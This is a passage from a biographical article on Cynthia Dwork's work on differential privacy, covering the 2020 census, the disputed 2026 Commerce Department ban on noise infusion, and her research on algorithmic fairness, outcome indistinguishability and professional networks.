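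A guarantee with a large ε may provide very little privacy. In 2017 researchers reverse-engineered Apple's software and found that it allowed a total privacy loss of up to 16 per day, though Apple had kept the loss for each item of data to 1 or 2. At ε = 16, the factor e^ε is almost nine million. In 2019 Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed people who had deployed differential privacy and found no agreement on how to choose ε. In their article, "Differential Privacy in Practice: Expose Your Epsilons!", they called for a public registry where organizations would disclose and explain their choices of ε.

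The Census Bureau did publish its value of ε for the 2020 census. It had used differential privacy since 2008 for OnTheMap, a tool that shows where people commute, but the census was a much bigger undertaking. The total ε for the redistricting data was 19.61, which is very weak as a worst-case guarantee. The bureau's defenders point out that it spread this budget over many tables and levels of geography, so an attacker looking for one fact about one person can learn much less than the total would allow. The bureau left the state populations exact.

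Many users nonetheless thought the data too noisy, and some states and civil rights groups argued that the errors hurt minorities most. Alabama sued in 2021, claiming that the figures would be too inaccurate for drawing districts, and a three-judge federal panel sided with the bureau that June. Dwork, Greenwood and King (2021) answered the accuracy complaint in a *Boston Globe* article, *There's a simple solution to the latest census fight*. Ruth Greenwood directs Harvard's Election Law Clinic, and Gary King is a political scientist who works on detecting gerrymanders. The three argued that the census exists to give accurate figures for whatever district the two residents of Liberty Island end up in, not to report those residents' age, sex and race.

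The arithmetic mostly supports them. If each block of 50 people has an independent error of about 3, a district made of 100 blocks has a typical error of about 30 in 5,000, or 0.6%, compared with 6% for a single block. However, before the bureau published the noisy counts, its TopDown algorithm adjusted them so that none was negative and all the levels added up. This introduces bias, because any error in an empty block's count must then be upward.

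Dwork and colleagues asked the bureau to publish the unadjusted counts too, which would let analysts correct the bias and calculate margins of error without reducing privacy. They noted that the bureau's previous method, swapping records between places, had also introduced biases from 1990 to 2010, which users could not correct because the bureau kept the details secret. The bureau released the unadjusted redistricting counts in 2023. The release helped statisticians more than town planners, who want one number that makes sense.

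Better processing can also reduce the error. "Denoising the US Census", a paper published in *Science* in November 2026, reports more accurate figures than TopDown's at the same level of privacy. But some of the mistrust had little to do with the size of the errors. Boyd and Sarathy (2026), in *Differential Perspectives*, argue that many users had treated census figures as exact, though miscounts and swapping had always made them uncertain, and that announcing the noise ended this belief.

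### The 2026 ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned "noise infusion" from all statistical products of the bureau and its sister agency, the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26), makes coarsening the preferred way to protect confidentiality and allows suppression, or withholding figures, only as a last resort. Besides differential privacy, it bans swapping and the random adjustments that have protected the Quarterly Workforce Indicators since 2002.

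The order's stated primary objective is to give the public "accurate and objective information". The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) adds that noise had raised concerns about whether people could trust the figures. Supporters also find the older methods more transparent and easier to understand, according to Brookings' *What's the noise?* (2026). They have a point, since anyone can see what "50 to 59" means, but readers of a noisy table that shows a handful of people of some group in a village can't tell whether those people exist. Scott Aaronson, who published Dwork's post on his blog, conceded in the comments that differential privacy can produce absurd-looking results, such as precincts with negative populations.

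But rounding counts to the nearest ten also introduces error. It typically puts them off by about 3, the same as Laplace noise at ε = 0.5, and turns every count below 5 into zero. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), a critique by an association of data users, accepts accuracy as a legitimate priority but argues that banning methods does not guarantee it. It notes that even critics of the 2020 methods are worried about the order.

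The line between permitted and forbidden methods is also odd. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* that bureau leaders told a statistics conference in August that they would still allow random subsampling and rounding up or down at random, because these leave the underlying records intact. Differential privacy can also leave the records intact, by adding Laplace noise to a finished total, yet the bureau counts it as banned.

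Within weeks, Dwork approached Aaronson at a theory conference, and she wrote the post with Abowd, Smith, Aloni Cohen, Jae June Lee, Jayshree Sarathy and Salil Vadhan. Besides giving the brewery example, they argue that people and businesses will stop answering surveys if they doubt their answers are safe. They ask readers to call their representatives in Congress and to save copies of the bureau's technical papers, some of which were already disappearing from government websites.

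Their harshest charge is that political interest rather than science drove the order. They quote the Center for Renewing America, founded by the White House budget director Russell Vought, which complained that differential privacy makes it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals", meaning their citizenship. The Census Bureau holds the raw answers, so noise only limits what anyone else, including an immigration agency, can learn from the published tables. The law already forbids the bureau to publish identifiable answers.

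Bureau officials at the August conference denied any political aim, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). But they also said that Vought's office had repeatedly raised concerns about noise, and Jarosz and colleagues describe leaked plans that cite the order as a reason to drop questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census. This is good evidence of political interest in the ban, but it does not show that the department wants to identify individuals.

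The post's legal complaint is weaker. Dwork and the co-signers write that the order bypassed required administrative procedures but do not name them. Jarosz and colleagues, including Lee, acknowledge that such orders are internal directives and do not need a public comment period.

Dwork published another *Boston Globe* article with Greenwood that summer. Hardy (2026) records in *Counted* that the two joined danah boyd and Sarathy on a panel at Harvard Law School on October 1. By then the government was also considering a citizenship question and a plan to reclassify noncitizens as nonresidents, and the privacy order had become part of a larger dispute over whom the census should count. In *Dear Civil Servants and the Ventriloquists behind the proposed residence rules*, Boyd (2026) counted more than 100,000 public comments on the proposed census rules by late October.

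The first visible effect came on August 4, when the bureau indefinitely postponed the 2025 figures from the American Community Survey, its main yearly source of local data on income, housing and work. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organizations, blamed the order for the delay. The figures came out on October 29 and were the survey's first under the new policy, according to CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). They cover places with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a simpler set of tables.

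The order is likely to hurt smaller places most, which depend on figures that pool five years of answers. APDU points out that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. On December 4 the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it was working to release the next five-year figures in January 2027. Four of the five years in them still have the old protections, and the first five-year release entirely without noise will be for 2029.

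Among the bureau's other products, most of the main economic indicators already rely on suppression and will hardly change. The bureau is still looking for a way to protect County Business Patterns, the series used in the brewery example. Agreements with 12 states require noise in some employment data, so the noise will stay until the agreements change.

The order remains in force, and the 2030 census is its hardest test. The last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. It had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and block figures for only some areas. Officials conceded in August that the bureau will no longer be able to publish some of its usual data. The bureau plans to publish sample tables for 2030 in mid-2027, along with simulated raw data that outsiders can use to check how accurate the new methods are and how well they protect people's privacy.

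## Fairness in automated decisions and work at Harvard

Dwork began working on fairness in 2011, nearly six years before she moved to Harvard. According to Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016), she wanted a new problem that, like privacy, had a social purpose. She also expected algorithms to influence which ads people saw, which loans they got and which colleges admitted them. With Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Richard Zemel, she asked what it would mean for such an algorithm to treat people fairly.

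### Equal rates can hide unfair choices

Statistical parity, a common definition of fairness, requires that groups receive a favorable decision at equal rates. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, showed how a firm could meet this requirement and still discriminate. Suppose 1,000 people from a majority and 100 from a minority apply for a job, and the firm interviews 10% of each group. It picks the 100 strongest majority applicants but deliberately picks ten minority applicants who will do badly. The rates are equal, but the best minority applicants are not interviewed, and the firm can later cite the poor interviews as a reason to ignore the group. A firm that carelessly chose its minority interviewees at random would do similar damage unintentionally.

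Hiding race or sex from the algorithm can also fail to prevent discrimination, because other data, such as months of browsing history, can reveal them. A bank that refuses loans in certain neighborhoods can likewise shut out a racial minority without recording anyone's race.

Hiding group membership can also make decisions worse. In one example, the most talented minority students go into science and engineering, while the most talented majority students go into finance. A program that selects for talent without data on group membership will tend to favor finance, because the majority is larger, and will pick the wrong students from the minority.

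### Individual fairness

Dwork and her co-authors proposed comparing people two at a time. They assumed a measure of distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y, which runs from 0 for people who are alike for the task at hand to 1 for people who are completely different. A decision rule M gives each person a probability of each outcome. It satisfies individual fairness if, for every pair,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

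where D is the gap between the two people's probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, D is simply the difference in their chances of a yes. If two loan applicants are at distance 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other must have at least 60% and at most 80%.

The firm with the rigged interviews fails this test because it interviews strong majority applicants and gives equally strong minority applicants no chance. An ordinary cutoff also fails, since a bank that approves everyone with a credit score of 700 and refuses everyone with 699 treats nearly identical people as differently as it can. To pass, the bank would have to raise the chance of approval gradually with the score and decide the cases in between by lottery.

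Giving everyone the same chance is always fair by this definition, but it's no use to a lender. "Fairness Through Awareness" therefore lets the lender specify the loss from each possible decision. It shows that linear programming, a standard optimization method, can find the fair rule with the lowest expected loss.

Differential privacy is a special case of this definition in which databases take the place of people. The distance between two databases is ε times the number of records that are in one but not the other, and D measures the ratio between the probabilities of a result (strictly, the logarithm of the largest such ratio) instead of their difference. For two databases that differ by one person's record, the fairness condition is the same as the 2006 privacy guarantee. Dwork and her coauthors also adapted a privacy algorithm by Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar to make fair decisions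 more efficiently.

Individual fairness leads to roughly equal approval rates across groups only if the groups are similar. If two groups are the same size, each member of one can be paired with a member of the other so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. If that average is 0.05, the groups' approval rates under a fair rule can differ by at most 5 percentage points, and some fair rule produces a gap that large.

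If the groups are far apart, the condition may not prevent abuse. When almost everyone in a minority has a low credit score, a lender can drive the group away by showing a hostile ad to everyone with a low score. For such cases, Dwork and her coauthors proposed "fair affirmative action", which matches minority members with counterparts in the majority and treats them alike. This equalizes the groups' rates while still treating similar people within each group similarly. Dwork compared it to the Texas policy of guaranteeing the top students at each high school a place at a state university.

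### Who decides which people are similar?

The definition works only if someone supplies the measure of distance. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) finds the definition appealing but questions where the measure would come from. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) points out that the people who set the policy must supply it, which isn't simple. They may also build bias into the measure. If a bank measures similarity by credit scores that reflect past discrimination, it can satisfy the definition and still continue the discrimination.

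*The Field Guide* also objects, not quite accurately, that individual fairness compares only similar people. The condition covers every pair, but it places almost no constraint on pairs at a distance close to 1.

Dwork and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that the measure was one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They argued that lenders and colleges already use such measures, openly or not, and should make them public. A regulator might impose a measure, or a civil rights organization might propose one, and the public could then debate and improve it. Publishing a measure would not remove the bias, but critics could challenge it more easily than a judgment hidden in a lender's software.

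By 2016 Dwork considered fairness a much harder problem than privacy. She told Quanta Magazine that she doubted "humans can agree on who should be treated similarly to whom". The answer also depends on the purpose. An advertiser may reasonably treat two people differently when selling hair products but not when selling loans. She still wanted the measure of similarity to be made public, though she expected the first attempts at one to be wrong.

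Dwork, Pitassi and Zemel had meanwhile tried to learn part of the measure from data. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) conceded in *Learning Fair Representations* that the earlier framework had to some extent turned the problem of fairness into one of finding a fair distance. Their program describes each person by how closely they match a set of prototypes, or typical profiles. It chooses the prototypes so that both groups match each one at the same rate, while keeping as much other information as possible and still predicting the outcome well. An impartial body could prepare these descriptions and give them to lenders instead of the original records.

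The program also learns how much each attribute should count, separately for each group. For example, economics grades might predict success at university in one community and sports in another. The team reported good results against earlier methods on three datasets, including one of 1,000 German bank customers. However, the program learns these weights partly by predicting recorded outcomes. If those records reflect biased decisions, the weights can reintroduce the bias they were meant to remove.

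Christina Ilvento later proposed learning the measure of similarity from a human judge, who would mostly answer easier questions, such as which of two applicants is more like a third. In *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), Michael Kim, Reingold and Guy Rothblum worked with a small sample of distances between people. No method can use such a sample to guarantee fairness for every pair of people, so they settled for guaranteeing that a program treats similar groups similarly on average, for a large but limited collection of comparisons.

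### Fair parts, unfair whole

Even with a perfect measure, fair decisions can combine into an unfair system. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) used the example of an employer and a seller of household goods competing for one ad space on a web page. Suppose two people are equally qualified for the job, and the employer bids for each of them 50% of the time. The seller bids for the first person 80% of the time and the second 20%, which is fair if their shopping habits differ enough. If the seller always outbids the employer, the first person sees the job ad only 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.5) and the second 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

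Dwork and Ilvento proved that this can happen with any two tasks, apart from trivial cases, and with any rule for choosing between competing bids. They cited a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker in which ads meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because some groups cost more to reach.

The simplest remedy is to choose the advertiser at random before looking at the person, and let only that advertiser decide whether to show an ad. With a fair coin, both people in the example would see the job ad 25% of the time. But the ad space would be empty more often (for the first person, 35% of the time instead of 10%), so a website would have a financial reason to refuse.

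College admissions can be unfair even when the colleges don't compete with each other. Suppose two students are at distance 0.1, and each of five colleges independently gives the first a 10% chance of admission and the second none. Every college is within the limit, but the first student has a 41% chance of getting into at least one, while the second has no chance.

Dwork and Ilvento concluded that an auditor who tests each component separately can't tell whether the whole system is fair. They also found that seemingly unfair components can sometimes combine into a fair whole, so an auditor may condemn a component of a fair system.

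### What a probability means for a one-time event

Many automated decisions rely on a predicted probability, such as a patient's chance of surviving five years. The patient lives through those years only once, so it is unclear what would make the prediction right. If a program uses only a patient's age and type of tumor, researchers can check the prediction by counting how many similar patients survived. But modern programs may use so much information that no two patients are alike.

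In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), Dwork, Kim and colleagues required that nobody be able to refute the predictions by observing what happens, rather than trying to identify a true probability. For example, predictions of patients' survival can be tested using two versions of the patients' files. One version contains the real outcomes. In the other, each outcome is drawn at random according to the prediction, so a patient with a 70% prediction has a 70% chance of surviving. The predictions pass if every test in a chosen class accepts files from the two versions almost equally often.

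Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible computation can distinguish the two groups. A program that predicts a 50% chance of survival for everyone then satisfies the definition, although the number is wrong for every patient. The definition requires the best prediction possible with limited computing power.

The team considered a medical board that might have four levels of access to the program:

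| What the board can examine | What this adds |
|---|---|
| Patients' files and outcomes | The basic comparison |
| The predictions for those patients too | A check of whether the percentages match what happened |
| The program's answer for any patient | Questions about patients outside the sample |
| The program's code | A full inspection |

The second level is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, a requirement that Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum had introduced in 2018. Among patients given a 70% chance of survival, about 70% must survive, both overall and within each of many groups.

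Programs that pass at the first two levels need not be much more complex than the tests. At the upper two levels, their complexity can grow far faster, and the team proved, under plausible assumptions, that some of this extra complexity is unavoidable. They argued that auditors should therefore be able to query the risk-scoring programs that US courts use, not just see past predictions. The proof supports the argument in principle, but it doesn't show that any program now in use would pass the weaker test and fail the stronger one.

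Accurate predictions can also reproduce existing unfairness. If biased managers rarely promote women, a program that predicts promotions well will give women low scores. In "From the Real Towards the Ideal" (2023), Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum worked out when outcomes from the real world are enough to predict how people would fare in a better one.

Dwork has continued this work with Pranay Tankala. In "Supersimulators" (2025), they proved that a program's predictions can withstand even tests more complex than the program itself, if the limit on the tests' complexity may depend on what is being predicted. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Dwork and Tankala. Other researchers are extending the idea beyond yes-or-no events, as in *Defensive Generation* (2026).

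### Hiring and professional networks

Some of this research came out of a Simons Foundation collaboration on the theory of algorithmic fairness, which Reingold directs. Dwork lists twelve other members in her CV, including Pitassi, Rothblum, Moni Naor and Jon Kleinberg. Her Hire Aspirations Institute at Harvard brings computer scientists together with specialists in law, economics, organizational behavior and critical race theory.

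People often hear about jobs through personal contacts, so a platform that suggests contacts can affect who gets hired. Dwork, Hays and colleagues modeled this as a game in *Equilibria, Efficiency, and Inequality in Network Formation for Hiring and Opportunity* (2024). Each person receives zero, one or two job opportunities by chance, can use only one, and passes any spare to a random contact. If that contact already has a job, the opportunity is wasted.

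Suppose everyone has a 25% chance of receiving two opportunities. Ann's only contact is Bob, and Cat's only contact is Dan. If Ann receives no opportunity, she has a 25% chance of getting one from Bob. Ann and Cat then connect, which raises this chance to 34% for each of them. But they now send half of their spare opportunities to each other, so Bob's and Dan's chances fall to 12.5%. The average across all four drops from 25% to about 23%.

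People who pursue their own interests therefore make too many connections in this model, even when connecting costs nothing. Unequal networks can also be stable when everyone starts out equal. A platform can make things worse with changes that seem sensible, such as making it easier to connect or showing who already has a job.

The next model, in *Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks through Link Recommendations* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2025), added groups with unequal prospects. In it, inequality can grow even if nobody prefers their own group, because privileged people have more to offer a contact and can be choosier. A platform can reduce the gap by recommending connections between privileged and unprivileged people, which makes those connections easier to form. Both papers are theoretical, so they show how a platform could affect inequality but don't measure how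 much any real platform does.

To steer connections, a platform also needs to predict which ones people will make. In "From Fairness to Infinity", another 2025 paper, Dwork, Chris Hays, Nicole Immorlica, Juan Perdomo and Tankala used outcome indistinguishability to predict these connections as a network changes.

### Data brokers, language models and census swapping

Dwork's recent work also goes beyond fairness. In "Medical Data for Sale" (2025), she, Diana Freed and five colleagues studied access to reproductive health information through data brokers, companies that trade in personal data. Differential privacy protects people only when the holder of the data chooses to apply it, so it is little help against a company that sells the records themselves.

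A language model's answer can change when a user lists the same options in a different order. In 2024 Dwork and four colleagues developed a method that guarantees the same answer for any order by hiding the order from the model, though it slightly reduces accuracy.

She also returned to the census in 2025 with Gary King and three others. They built their own version of the Census Bureau's secret swapping method from bureau publications, court documents and conversations with employees. Swapping and the 2020 method could bias figures in different directions, even when their errors were about the same size.

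### Talking about algorithms in public

Dwork has also made the case for fairness to general audiences. In a *New York Times* interview, excerpted in The Living Library's *Algorithms and Bias*, she explained that a fair decision sometimes requires using sensitive information, even if people's instinct may be to hide it. She saw "grounds for optimism" about teaching algorithms not to discriminate. In June 2018, she spoke on "Making Algorithms Play Fair" in the Royal Society's "You and AI" series. According to George's *Harvard professor tackles algorithms, prediction, and fairness in lecture at Northeastern*, she later lectured at Northeastern University on why it is difficult to build unbiased algorithms from biased data and why researchers should still aim high. In her Quanta interview, she discusses algorithms that sort people and takes no position on more advanced AI.
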